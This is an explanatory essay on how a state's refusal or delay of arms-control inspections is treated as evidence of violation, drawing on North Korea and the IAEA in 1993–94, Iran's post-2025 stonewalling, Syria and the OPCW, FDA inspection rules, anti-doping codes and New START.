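# Refusal or Delay of a Requested Inspection as Evidence of Violation

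## What a refused inspection can mean

Many arms control agreements allow inspectors to visit sites suspected of forbidden work, but the inspectors need the host government to let them in. When a government refuses or keeps delaying a visit, the other parties have to decide what that proves and what they may do about it, without knowing what is inside. Governments have faced this problem over nuclear and chemical weapons for decades. An agreement limiting advanced AI would raise the same problem with data centres.

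North Korea in February 1993 is a good first example. The country had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1985, promising not to acquire nuclear weapons. Its inspection agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material is not used in weapons, came into force in April 1992. North Korea then declared a small quantity of plutonium, which it said came from a single round of reprocessing (separating plutonium from used reactor fuel) in 1990. The IAEA's samples were inconsistent with that account. In a statement to the UN Security Council, IAEA director general Hans Blix (1993) compared the declared plutonium and the declared waste to two gloves that don't match, which suggests that there are two more somewhere. The analysis could not determine whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

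The inspectors looked for the waste because it is much harder to hide than plutonium. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but by Blix's figures each kilogram produces about 200 cubic metres of waste. Two places at the Nyongbyon nuclear centre seemed likely to contain it. One was a building that two IAEA officials had visited in September 1992. Their hosts told them it had one storey, and they saw some military equipment inside. Satellite pictures from the construction period showed a lower storey, which landscaping had since hidden. The other place had the layout of a waste store, and pictures from that autumn showed it being covered with earth, with the road erased and new trees and shrubs on top.

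On 9 February 1993 the IAEA formally asked for access to both sites and permission to take samples. North Korea replied on 15 February, offering to send experts to Vienna to discuss the discrepancies but not accepting the visits. It insisted that both sites were military and had nothing to do with nuclear work. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) records that North Korea also objected that the agency was relying on information from a third party. In March the government announced it was leaving the NPT and said it was "totally inconceivable to lay our military sites open to the enemies".

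A government hiding plutonium would have sent that reply, but a government that kept an ordinary arms depot at Nyongbyon and believed its enemies were picking the inspectors' targets would have sent much the same one. The plutonium explanation was stronger mostly because of evidence from before the refusal: the samples, the buried storey and the new trees. The refusal added to that evidence, but it is not obvious how much.

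### Why agreements need inspectors on the ground

States accept inspection to gain confidence that other parties are keeping their promises and to show that they are keeping their own, according to Mohamed ElBaradei, Blix's successor at the IAEA, writing in *Disarmament Forum* (1999), a journal of UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Satellites can provide some of the evidence. At Nyongbyon they revealed that a lower storey existed, but only someone taking samples on site could have established what was in it. ElBaradei also acknowledged that an inspection can confirm only that nothing irregular appears to be happening at one location at one moment, which falls well short of showing that a whole country is in compliance.

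Most inspections are routine visits to sites the state itself has declared. A sensible state that wanted to cheat would do so at an undeclared site, so the stronger agreements also allow inspections to be requested when something looks wrong.

The IAEA's version is the *special inspection*. If the agency considers the information it has from a state inadequate for its job, it may ask for information or access to places beyond those it sees routinely. The agency and the state must then consult at once. If they cannot agree, the IAEA's Board of Governors, a council of member states, can declare the access "essential and urgent" and call on the state to provide it without delay. Before 1993 the IAEA had never used this power against an undeclared site.

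A *challenge inspection* is a short-notice inspection of a suspected site, requested by someone who doubts compliance. The best-developed rules are in the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans chemical weapons. Under its *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* article, any member state can demand a challenge inspection at any facility or location in any other member state, and the challenged state must allow it. The IAEA's own staff decide to ask for a special inspection, whereas a challenge comes from another government, quite possibly a hostile one.

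Either sort of visit could expose secrets unrelated to the inspection. The standard safeguard is *managed access*, which means access under agreed limits that protect those secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* rules allow hosts to clear papers off desks, cover equipment, and log off computers. Hosts may also restrict chemical analysis to whether listed chemicals are present or absent, and ask inspectors to pick a certain number of buildings at random instead of touring them all. A host that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to settle the suspicion some other way, and it may not use secrecy to conceal a violation.

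### Who asks, who decides and who punishes

The *inspected party* is the state, or the firm or person within a state, that receives the request for access. The *governing body* is the council or board that rules on compliance under the agreement. For the IAEA, this is the Board of Governors; for chemical weapons, it is mainly an Executive Council of 41 member states.

Edward Ifft notes in *Witness for the Prosecution* that an inspection team may report an "ambiguity" but not a "violation". One reason is that a judgement on compliance may need information from many sources, and the team has only what it saw on one site on one day. This limit also makes the work at the site less confrontational. After a challenge inspection, the team must assess in its report how much access and co-operation it got. The Executive Council reads the report and considers whether non-compliance occurred and whether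 the accuser abused the right to request an inspection.

The council can stop a challenge inspection before it starts only if a three-quarters majority votes to block it within 12 hours of receiving the request, because it considers the inspection frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that decision.

Punishment mostly comes from other bodies. The IAEA's board reports non-compliance to the Security Council and the General Assembly, and can demand that the state correct it. The Executive Council can recommend measures to the conference of all the member states, which can take grave cases to the UN. As Ifft points out, these treaty bodies' decisions do not bind states as Security Council decisions do, and the Security Council may choose to do nothing. Trevor Findlay's *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*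 found that none of the IAEA's non-compliance cases had followed the written process.

### Four roles for a refusal

A state's refusal of an inspection can play at least four roles, each with its own standard of proof.

The simplest meaning of a refused inspection is a *procedural breach*, a violation of the duty to admit inspectors, whatever the site contains. This is usually easy to prove, since the inspectors came to the site and were not let in. John Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, treats refusal to co-operate as a possible form of non-compliance in its own right, alongside the diversion of nuclear material to weapons.

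Refusal can also be evidence of a *substantive violation*, which means doing what the agreement forbids, such as making nerve agent or diverting plutonium. *Technology and politics*, a chapter in a 1985 book on verification from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), illustrates this common-sense reasoning by observing that a bank robber does not invite the police to certify the crime. Lawyers call this an *adverse inference*, a conclusion of fact drawn against a party because it withheld evidence it controls. An adverse inference can be strong or weak, and it is weighed with all the other evidence.

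A *rebuttable presumption* is stronger than an adverse inference. It is a conclusion that stands unless the party it burdens disproves it. Suppose the governing body has little evidence beyond the refusal itself. If the rules only allow an adverse inference, the body can still decide that the refusal doesn't persuade it. Under a rebuttable presumption of guilt, it must find against an inspected party that offers no rebuttal.

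Carlson gives the usual standard of proof in international fact-finding as the balance of probabilities, meaning more likely than not. He argues that under this standard, the IAEA's board cannot conclude that some material was for weapons just because it doesn't know what the material was for. The same caution seems right when inspectors are kept out of a building.

Third, a refused inspection can lead to a finding of *inability to verify*, which means that compliance cannot be confirmed. Without samples from Nyongbyon, the IAEA could not confirm that North Korea's declaration was complete, and this would have been true even if the declaration had been accurate. Such a finding does not establish what the state did, but IAEA agreements allow the board to report a state on this ground without proving diversion. According to Carlson, the drafters saw how hard definitive proof would be to get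 and did not want a standard that nobody could meet in practice.

Finally, a refusal can trigger consequences. The parties agree, or one of them quietly decides, that a refusal will lead to a referral, a penalty or the end of the deal. SIPRI quotes an account of American planning that assumed a guilty party would probably refuse inspection, and that the refusal would itself be the breach. Inspection would then work "not as an information-getting device but as a trigger mechanism". A US senator said of a nuclear test ban that if the Russians kept inspectors out "for any reason at all", it was time to end the whole thing. A trigger works regardless of what anyone believes about the contents of the site. North Korea complained of such a trigger in its March 1993 statement, which accused the United States of planning to turn a refusal into a charge before the Security Council.

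A government can breach a treaty's procedures by refusing an inspection without having committed the substantive violation it is suspected of. Suppose a country that has signed the chemical weapons treaty owns a heavily guarded plant that takes in solvents by the tanker and makes a secret radar-absorbing paint for military aircraft. A neighbour suspects nerve agent and asks for a challenge inspection, and the government turns the team away at the gate without offering any alternative. The refusal is a procedural breach, even if the plant is later shown to make only paint. But the country has committed no substantive violation, whatever other members believe, because it has made no chemical weapons. The inspectors are right to report that they cannot verify compliance, and others can reasonably treat the refusal as evidence of nerve agent, even though the plant makes none.

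Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), non-compliance with an inspection agreement violates Article III, the duty to accept safeguards on all nuclear material. Whether it also violates Article II, the promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, depends on the circumstances, as Carlson explains in *Defining Noncompliance*.

### The dilemma

If refusing an inspection has no consequences, violators will refuse. SIPRI considers it obvious that no state will volunteer for an inspection it expects to expose a violation, and no international body can force its way in. Challenge inspections would then catch only careless violators, and only honest parties would put up with the intrusion.

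If refusal counts as proof of a violation, the guilty can't escape blame by refusing inspection, but an innocent paint factory that refuses will be judged guilty too. SIPRI lists legitimate reasons to refuse, including military secrets, commercial secrets, and good grounds to think that the accuser wants to harass and embarrass the accused. It also warns that a state that wants to escape from a treaty could make a false challenge at a site it knows the other side will never open, then blame the treaty's collapse on the refusal.

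Governments that are not cheating can also be reluctant to admit inspectors. When the question came up over the naval treaties of the 1920s, the US Secretary of State declared that his country would "not tolerate the supervision of any outside body". Decades later, in the first round of US–Soviet strategic arms talks, the Americans suggested inspections on request, with no violation if a request was refused. The Soviets still objected because they worried about the political consequences of refusing. That worry was reasonable, since an agreement can settle the legal meaning of a refusal but has much less control over what others conclude from it.

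In 1985, SIPRI thought the problem left the prospects for any system of challenge inspections "virtually nil". That was too pessimistic, since the chemical weapons treaty adopted such a system in 1993. But Jonathan Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, reported that more than five years after the treaty took effect, no state had requested a challenge inspection, even though the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violations.

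Managed access is the best reason to think the dilemma is less severe than it looks. If a host can protect its secrets with shrouds and locked screens, it has fewer innocent reasons to keep inspectors out. British officials ran trial challenge inspections at their own government's facilities and concluded, according to Tucker's volume, that some form of access is possible in even the most sensitive building. On that evidence, the paint factory could have covered its vats and let the team in with a test that reported only whether listed chemicals were present. Refusing such limited access would look considerably worse than refusing an unrestricted inspection.

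The British trials are limited as evidence, though, because they involved small teams and a host that wanted the exercise to succeed. North Korea did not view the IAEA's inspection so favorably. In March 1993 Blix offered to discuss ways to limit the exposure of military secrets, provided that the inspectors could still take their samples. North Korea also rejected this offer. It said it feared that the United States would demand access to one military site today and another tomorrow, and covering equipment at the first site would not prevent further demands.

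## When delay counts as refusal

North Korea turned down the visits to Nyongbyon after six days, so its refusal was clear. A government can also keep inspectors out for much longer without ever saying no. By November 2026, Iran had gone seventeen months without letting the IAEA back into the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran said it could not discuss monitoring while it faced military threats, according to *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026). Its ambassador added that blaming Iran for the disruption would reverse cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), by the Iranian state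 broadcaster Press TV.

Whether a delay counts as refusal depends on the rule. Under a well-drafted rule, it does when the inspected party has received a valid request, has not given the required access by the deadline, and has no excuse that the rule accepts. The two sides can dispute each of these conditions.

### A valid request and a deadline

Keeping inspectors out counts as refusal only if someone was entitled to demand the inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a government that wants a challenge inspection must identify the site, with coordinates to the nearest second if possible. It must also name the provisions it thinks the other state may be breaking and give the information behind its suspicion. Under the nuclear test ban treaty, which is not yet in force, an inspection would need the votes of at least 30 of the 51 members of an executive council (Chalmers and Wingo,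 2024, *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*). A state that kept inspectors out before that vote would not be refusing an inspection.

National law can add conditions. If the owner of an American site withholds consent to a challenge inspection, the US government must first obtain a criminal search warrant based on probable cause, under a statute in *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, the part of the US Code on foreign affairs. An owner who says no before the warrant arrives has probably not yet refused an inspection under American law, even if the treaty's time limit is already running. The convention partly allows for this, because hosts may take account of constitutional limits on searches. Another section of the statute lets the president deny an inspection outright on national security grounds. That is harder to reconcile with the convention, which lets a host protect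 its secrets but still requires it to provide access.

The deadlines for a challenge inspection run from the team's arrival at the point of entry, usually an airport, after at least 12 hours' notice. If the host accepts the accuser's boundary around the site, it must get the team there within 36 hours. If it objects, it has 24 hours to propose another boundary and must still get the team to that one within the same 36 hours. The two sides may then negotiate for up to 72 more hours. The host must allow access inside the original boundary within 108 hours of the team's arrival.

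A host can therefore stall for four and a half days without breaking the rules, but other requirements limit what it gains. Its alternative boundary must enclose all of the original one. From 12 hours after the team arrives, the host must record every vehicle that leaves the site. Once the inspectors reach the boundary, they film the exits and may search outgoing vehicles under managed access. They may not search private cars or departing staff, so people could still carry out small items undetected.

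Other deadlines are much vaguer. The IAEA's board can call for access "without delay", and the agency's November 2026 report on Iran asked for verification "without further delay", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Because neither phrase sets a specific time limit, a government can always maintain that it isn't late yet.

### Stalling escorts, rejected inspectors and partial access

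Once an inspection team is in the country, the host can slow it down in many ways without refusing it access. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *General Rules of Verification* address the most predictable ones. Site staff may brief the inspectors before they start, but for no more than three hours. Escorts may accompany the team but must not delay or hinder it.

The rules on names and visas are meant to settle disputes early, so a state must object to an inspector before it knows what that person will inspect. Each state receives a list of proposed inspectors and has 30 days to reject any of them. It may object to someone later, but the objection takes effect only after another 30 days, and once the state has notice of an inspection, it cannot remove anyone from that team. It must also give the inspectors multiple-entry visas, valid for at least two years, within 30 days of acknowledging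 the list.

A team from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the convention, was checking whether Syria had declared all its chemical weapons. Syria obstructed the team by refusing a visa to its lead technical expert and making financial and other demands. OPCW's *Accession of the Syrian Arab Republic to the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023) records 24 rounds of consultations up to February 2021, but the OPCW could not hold a twenty-fifth because of these obstacles. According to a United Nations account of a Security Council briefing, Syria made the expert's exclusion a condition of the next round. The OPCW sent a smaller team twice in 2023, but it achieved little without technical consultations.

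Syria's conduct still seems to count as a refusal, even though it had allowed visits and the deadlines for challenge inspections did not apply to these consultations. Objecting to one expert and accepting an equally qualified replacement is ordinary friction, but Syria was offering meetings that could not achieve their purpose.

If a host withholds something under managed access and offers no alternative, it has refused that part of the inspection. Offering a different site is not a substitute, because the host owes access to the site named in the request. Offering a different date may be acceptable if there is a good reason for it.

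### A worked definition from drug regulation

The most detailed account of good and bad reasons for delay comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which inspects drug factories. In 2012 Congress added a clause to federal drug law about any factory or warehouse whose owner, operator or agent "delays, denies, or limits an inspection, or refuses to permit entry or inspection". Congress told the FDA to define those words, and in 2017 it extended the clause to medical devices. The current definitions are in the FDA's guidance *Circumstances that Constitute Delaying, Denying, Limiting, or Refusing a Drug or Device* (2024), which, unlike the clause, is not binding.

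A factory *delays* an inspection if it won't agree to a start date, or asks for a later one, without a reasonable explanation. It also delays an inspection if it is slow to produce records or leaves the investigator in a conference room for an unreasonable time without the necessary documents or people. *Denying* includes turning the investigator away at the door, or sending the staff home and saying the factory isn't making anything that day. *Limiting* means giving less access than the law requires, for example by halting production so the investigator can't observe it, blocking photographs or samples, or handing over a spreadsheet with columns deleted. *Refusing* includes doing nothing, such as not unlocking a door or not answering the phone when employees are clearly at work.

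For most of these acts the guidance also gives explanations that the agency might accept:

- A factory that makes a drug only once a month may ask for a date when the investigator can see it being made.
- Staff may keep the investigator out of a sterile area until he or she has put on the right gown.
- An unannounced visit may find the factory closed for scheduled maintenance.
- Records may take longer because there are a great many of them, because they are stored elsewhere, or because they need translating.

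The agency also allows for weather, security and holidays when it schedules a visit. In nearly all these cases, the obstacle is specific, the investigator can check that it exists, and the investigator gets access once it is gone. Under the guidance, when records are late, the factory and the agency should also agree on how long the delay will last.

If there is no reasonable explanation for the delay, the law deems the drugs adulterated, the same legal category as contaminated drugs, and the company may not ship them across state lines. No one has to test the drugs, and a test showing they were pure would not help the company, because the clause concerns how it treated the inspection. This is harsher than a rebuttable presumption, which the company could defeat by proving that the drugs were fine.

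Delaying, denying, limiting and refusing an inspection all lead to the same consequence, so the FDA never has to identify when delay becomes refusal. The agency accepts that these categories overlap, and treats ignoring its attempts to make contact as an example of both delay and refusal. A company therefore gains nothing by stalling instead of refusing. The weakness of this approach is that much depends on the word "reasonable", and the agency seeking entry is the first to judge what is reasonable. Governments are unlikely to trust a rival with that power, so a fixed deadline and a short list of accepted excuses look more realistic for a treaty.

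Iran's security excuse is a hard test of this approach. Security is a recognised reason to reschedule, and the danger was real, since attacks hit Iranian nuclear facilities again in the war that began on 28 February 2026. But the excuse has no end date, and Iran used it to decline talks as well as visits, even though the IAEA was asking only for "incremental steps". The sites include an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025 and has never let the agency inspect, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). A government in Iran's position could reply that any inspection would show its attackers what had survived, a worry that drug companies don't have. That might justify limits on what inspectors record and whom they tell, but it is a weaker reason for declining to talk. By the standards of drug regulation, declining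 to talk looks like refusal.

### Wilful delay and compelling justification

Other rules depend on the inspected party's state of mind. Section 103.5 of the US *Regulations for Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1999; 22 CFR 103.5) forbids American firms and individuals to "willfully" refuse a chemical weapons inspection or "disrupt, delay or otherwise impede" one. A manager who delays an inspection because he has honestly lost the keys has not broken the rule. The government has to show that the delay was willful, which is difficult because deliberate stalling looks so much like incompetence.

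The civil penalty is up to $48,119 for each violation, and every further day is a separate violation, so ten days of wilful delay could cost $481,190. A knowing violation can also lead to up to a year in prison. Withholding a sample may also be a violation, unless the government decides that one of several conditions is not met, for instance because taking it would be unsafe or threaten national security.

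Anti-doping rules are stricter about carelessness. Under Article 2.3 in the World Anti-Doping Agency's *Redline 2021 World Anti-Doping Code and 2027 World Anti-Doping Code*, athletes commit a violation if they evade sample collection, or if they refuse or fail to give a sample "without compelling justification" after an authorised person has notified them. Evading and refusing require intent, but failing to give a sample can be a violation through negligence alone. "Compelling" sounds more demanding than the FDA's "reasonable", though neither the article nor its official comment defines the word. The wording is the same in the 2027 code, which Sport Integrity Australia expects to come into force on 1 January 2027. Strictness makes sense for athletes because giving a sample takes little time and the body can clear some drugs within days.

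### What a delay can destroy

A long delay can lose some evidence while leaving other evidence available. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) describes a site near Aleppo that former Syrian weapons experts disclosed in August 2025. It held undeclared containers for precursors, the ingredients of chemical weapons, and 75 undeclared cylinders. The visit depended partly on security conditions, and the team did not arrive until 27 January 2026. By then more than a dozen large containers were empty and the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials first said they didn't know where the cylinders were. They later said the cylinders had left the site on 24 December and had reportedly ended up in a local scrapyard, where the inspectors saw pieces that might have come from gas cylinders. The OPCW probably lost most of the evidence the cylinders could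 have provided during the five-month delay, but it could still take eight samples from the empty containers.

This delay is weak evidence against the Syrian government, which had taken power only in December 2024 and had handed over 34 boxes of documents earlier that January. It also had an independent reason to wait. But the cylinders were lost, just as they would have been if the government had stalled on purpose, and any rule on delay has to allow for that.

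Nuclear evidence varies even more in how long it lasts. Xenon-133, a radioactive gas that nuclear explosions produce, loses half its activity about every five days. According to Chalmers and Wingo, a state that sought clarification through the test ban treaty's council might wait 96 hours for an answer. The xenon would lose about 40% of its activity in that time, and about 98% in a month. Plutonium-239 takes about 24,000 years to lose half its activity, so traces of it will outlast any diplomatic delay unless someone cleans them up. Chemical agents can break down too, but inspectors can test for the breakdown products.

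An unexplained delay of a week is therefore more suspicious when the evidence fades quickly. A violator then gains a lot from waiting, an innocent party usually gains nothing, and a clean result afterwards doesn't prove much. When the evidence lasts, a violator gains less from the same week, and a late inspection can still show whether a violation occurred. Deadlines should be shortest where traces fade fastest. Monitoring the exits also helps by limiting what the host can remove during the delay. Over seventeen months these differences matter much less, since a state has time to dismantle equipment and move material however long its traces would have lasted.

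The table below applies the rules to five borderline acts. The entries are interpretations of the rules' wording, because the enforcement bodies have not ruled on these exact cases. In the anti-doping column, the inspected party is an athlete and the inspector is a doping control official.

| Act | US drug rule | 22 CFR 103.5 | Anti-doping Article 2.3 | Chemical weapons treaty (challenge inspection) |
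|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for a later date and gives no reason | Delay | Violation if wilful | Failure to submit | Breach if access comes after 108 hours |
| Lets inspectors in, then leaves them waiting | Delay, once the wait is unreasonable | Violation if wilful | Failure to submit, if the official leaves without a sample | Breach if escorts hold up the team |
| Grants entry but blocks sampling | Limiting | Possible violation, unless the government finds that a condition for sampling is not met | Refusal, unless the justification is compelling | Negotiable, if the host offers another way to settle the suspicion |
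| Rejects one inspector by name | Probably denial | Violation if wilful | Refusal, if the official was authorised | Breach once the state has notice of the inspection |
| Insists on protective clothing first | Accepted | Accepted, unless it is a pretext | Accepted, if a sample follows promptly | Accepted, if it is a site safety rule |

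## How treaty bodies turn refusal into a finding

A government that misses a deadline for access may already be in breach, but there are few consequences until a body with authority makes a formal finding. The IAEA's Board of Governors made such a finding against North Korea in 1993, just over seven weeks after the IAEA requested access. The IAEA's report on the case reproduces many of the messages from both sides, so readers can see what the board relied on at each step.

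### North Korea: from discrepancies to a formal request

The IAEA's samples differed from North Korea's declaration in three ways. The mix of isotopes in the declared waste indicated that undeclared plutonium should exist. The declared plutonium implied waste that nobody had shown the inspectors. The analyses also indicated several rounds of reprocessing, but North Korea had declared only one. Errors in a first declaration are common, as Blix told the Security Council in a briefing the IAEA published. Closer investigation normally clears them up, but this time it cleared up only minor ones.

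The IAEA first tried to see the two suspected waste sites without using its special powers. At the end of November 1992 it asked informally, relying on the atomic energy minister's earlier invitation to visit sites whether or not North Korea had declared them. The minister answered that taking samples would not be "normal" on such a visit, but he didn't refuse the request. In January senior officials went to Pyongyang for three days, and then an inspection team spent nearly two weeks there discussing the discrepancies, but neither group got into the sites.

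Blix made the formal request on 9 February. He asked for operating and waste records as well as access to the two sites, and attached a list of the main inconsistencies. A North Korean delegation came to Vienna on 20 and 21 February with some relevant data about its reactor, but nothing that explained the mismatch.

These months of talks were useful to the IAEA as evidence. Article 73 of the inspection agreement, which covers special inspections, counts the state's explanations as part of the information that the agency may find inadequate. By February the IAEA had heard the explanations several times and could show why they failed.

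### "Essential and urgent"

The board met in closed session so that IAEA staff could show it confidential data and the satellite pictures. On 25 February it adopted resolution GOV/2636 without a vote. It decided that access to the information and the two sites was "essential and urgent", and told Blix to report back within a month.

That phrase comes from Article 18 of the agreement. Until 25 February, North Korea could present its refusal as one side of a disagreement over extra access. Once the board used the phrase, its call for access applied even if North Korea formally disputed what the agreement meant, so North Korea couldn't use arbitration to delay the inspectors.

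Blix asked North Korea to let a team visit on 16 March. On 10 March the minister replied that his government was reserving consideration of the visit because Team Spirit, a joint American and South Korean military exercise, had put the country in a state of "semi-war". Blix answered the same day that this could not suspend the agreement. Two days later North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT.

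Leaving the treaty requires three months' notice, and the inspection agreement remained in force as long as North Korea was a member, so the announcement did not change North Korea's obligations to the inspectors that spring. North Korea nonetheless told Blix on 16 March that it could not receive any inspection teams. On 18 March the board adopted another resolution, GOV/2639, again without a vote, which confirmed that the agreement remained in force and set a meeting for 31 March. Blix warned the minister that without access he would have to report non-compliance at that meeting. On 30 March the minister offered to consult on the agreement in general, but said that special inspections could not be discussed.

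### Two findings on 1 April

On 1 April 1993, the IAEA's board found North Korea in non-compliance with its inspection agreement, according to the text of resolution GOV/2645 in the IAEA's *Report by the Director General on the Implementation of the Resolution* (1993). The board also found that the IAEA was "not able to verify that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material to weapons. It reported both findings to the Security Council, the General Assembly and all IAEA members.

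The non-compliance finding rested on North Korea's obstruction of inspectors. Blix's report to the board listed its refusal of both the special inspection and *ad hoc* inspections, which check a country's first declaration. The second refusal mattered because even a board member who accepted everything North Korea said about its military sites would have had to explain why inspectors could not visit declared nuclear facilities either.

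The board based its finding of inability to verify on Article 19, which lets it report a state without proof of diversion. Before using Article 19, the board must consider how much assurance earlier inspections provided and give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it. A state can't take such a finding to arbitration because the agreement's arbitration clause specifically excludes these findings.

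The two findings also have different legal effects. Under the IAEA's statute the board "shall" report non-compliance to the Security Council, whereas under Article 19 it "may" report an inability to verify. The non-compliance finding alone would have required the board to report the case. By also reporting its inability to verify, the board told the Council that the refusal mattered because nobody outside North Korea could account for its plutonium.

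Neither finding accused North Korea of diverting plutonium or building a bomb. Blix went further when he told the Council that the agency's findings "point to the existence of plutonium which has not been declared". He based that conclusion on the samples, not on the refusal, which had stopped the IAEA from taking further samples that might have resolved the matter.

Keeping the findings separate avoided a problem with the term "non-compliance". Fisher and Mayhew point out in *Safeguards Non-Compliance and the Utility of Arbitration Under Safeguards Agreements* that the statute does not define the term and that the model text for agreements like North Korea's never uses it. The IAEA's first draft of the inability clause did mention compliance, but that reference was removed after consultations with member states. Fisher and Mayhew think it is too broad to define non-compliance as any case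 where the agency can't verify non-diversion, because inspectors may be unable to reach a nuclear plant in a war zone through no fault of the government that owns it.

### Testing the claim that the sites were military

North Korea's best argument was that the agreement covered only nuclear material in peaceful activities. If the two sites were ordinary military installations with no nuclear material, inspectors had no right to be there, and letting them in would help an enemy that had supplied the intelligence.

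Accepting a government's claim that a site is military assumes the answer to the question the inspection was meant to settle. It would also let any government exempt any building by making the same claim. Blix replied that the IAEA had specific evidence linking both sites to nuclear waste, and that both were inside a nuclear centre.

The agreement also contained no general exemption for the military. Article 14 allows a state to withdraw nuclear material from inspection for non-weapon military use, but the state must first notify the IAEA and agree on arrangements with it. North Korea never invoked this clause, and maintained that the sites contained nothing nuclear.

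North Korea's own conduct also weakened the argument. It had already let two IAEA officials into the disputed building in September 1992. In the message of 30 March it cited its "access to important military sites" as proof of good faith, less than three weeks after saying that opening such sites was inconceivable. The officials had also visited another suspected site that September, become convinced that it had nothing to do with nuclear work, and dropped it. North Korea had therefore already seen a visit clear a site.

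The state of semi-war can't explain North Korea's refusal, because it began on 9 March and North Korea had declined the formal request on 15 February. North Korea may still have been sincerely worried, since tension over the coming exercise was already rising in January.

The complaint about foreign intelligence has more merit. The IAEA first became suspicious because of its own samples, but it relied on another government's pictures to decide where to look. A country that was still technically at war had reason to dislike this. This concern might justify strict limits on what inspectors could record and pass on, which the IAEA had offered to discuss. It doesn't justify a complete refusal under the agreement, but it helps explain why an innocent government might have refused anyway.

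### What the finding achieved

On 11 May 1993 the Security Council passed resolution 825, which called on North Korea to comply and asked Blix to keep consulting, but imposed no sanctions. North Korea called the resolution interference in its internal affairs, according to the UN Security Council's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1993). On 11 June, North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the NPT for "as long as it considers it necessary", a day before the withdrawal was due to take effect.

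North Korea then undercut what had looked like a success for the Council by claiming that the suspension gave it a unique status and that it now owed the IAEA only "continuity of safeguards", which in practice meant letting inspectors service cameras and seals. The IAEA insisted that the whole agreement applied. North Korea was slow to issue visas for a team that came in August 1993, and then let it do only part of its work. The IAEA's inability to verify had started with two suspected waste sites, but by December Blix was telling the board that inspections no longer gave any meaningful assurance even about the installations North Korea had declared.

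The worst loss came the following spring, at the small reactor that had produced the plutonium. North Korea maintained that the fuel inside was the reactor's first load. If it had secretly replaced an earlier load, the old fuel could have been the source of undeclared plutonium. Inspectors could check this by setting aside selected fuel rods as they came out and measuring them later, and the IAEA had explained this procedure as early as February 1993. In May 1994 North Korea began unloading the reactor without following the procedure. The IAEA offered three workable alternatives, and North Korea accepted none. By early June inspectors could no longer make the check, and the IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement Between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1994) describes the situation as "irreversible".

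On 10 June 1994 the IAEA's board found that North Korea was continuing to widen its non-compliance, and suspended the agency's non-medical assistance to the country. North Korea quit the agency three days later, though it remained bound by the inspection agreement and let some inspectors stay.

In September 1994 the IAEA reported no change in the original discrepancies, and it still couldn't tell whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. Inspectors had also taken samples and radiation readings at the reprocessing plant, where seals had been broken and cameras had stopped for part of the period between February 1993 and March 1994. The preliminary results gave no sign that North Korea had reprocessed recently used fuel during the gap. North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, doesn't establish what it had hidden in 1992, because by 2006 it had also had years to extract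 plutonium from the fuel it unloaded in 1994.

### Russia: a finding by the other party

New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had no equivalent of the IAEA's board. Each side could inspect the other up to 18 times a year and judged the results for itself. The two governments discussed problems in a joint commission. When the US Senate approved the treaty, it required a yearly report that either certified Russian compliance or explained in detail what was wrong. The United States, itself a party to the dispute, made its January 2023 finding against Russia in one of these reports.

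The United States and Russia paused New START inspections in March 2020 because of COVID-19. In August 2022 the United States gave notice that it wanted to resume them, and Russia responded by exempting all its facilities, citing a clause in the treaty's protocol that allows temporary exemptions. According to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), an article in the *American Journal of International Law*, the State Department called this invalid because the clause was meant for specific conditions at specific facilities and Russia had not named any.

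Russia said it refused inspections because American visa and travel restrictions kept its inspectors from reaching the United States. If true, this was a serious complaint, since Russia had agreed to reciprocal inspections. The United States said nothing prevented Russian inspectors from coming. The joint commission was the obvious place to resolve the dispute, but Russia called off the commission's November 2022 meeting shortly before it was due and then refused to reschedule it, which the State Department counted as another breach.

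The Russian Foreign Ministry (2023) also argued that the two countries had signed the treaty in "fundamentally different political realities", when they were trying to build mutual trust. This is a weak excuse for refusing inspections, because states need inspections most when they don't trust each other.

The State Department was much more careful about the warheads themselves. The treaty allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, and in September 2022 Russia had declared 1,549. The department reported that it could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the limit throughout 2022, which the Arms Control Association noted was a concern and not a finding of non-compliance. The department thought Russia was probably under the limit at the end of the year. Any earlier excess was not militarily significant, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's account of the report.

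The department could easily have accused its rival of exceeding the limit, since the rival was one warhead below it and had just shut out the inspectors. The department's restraint makes its finding on inspections more credible, even though it was judging its own case.

Inspections mattered so much here because a satellite can photograph a missile silo but can't show how many warheads are on the missile inside. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) explains that at each missed inspection of a missile or submarine base, Russia would have had to declare the number of warheads on every deployed missile there, and the Americans would then have chosen one missile to check. They could check at most ten missiles a year, too few to count the whole arsenal, but the risk of being caught discouraged false declarations.

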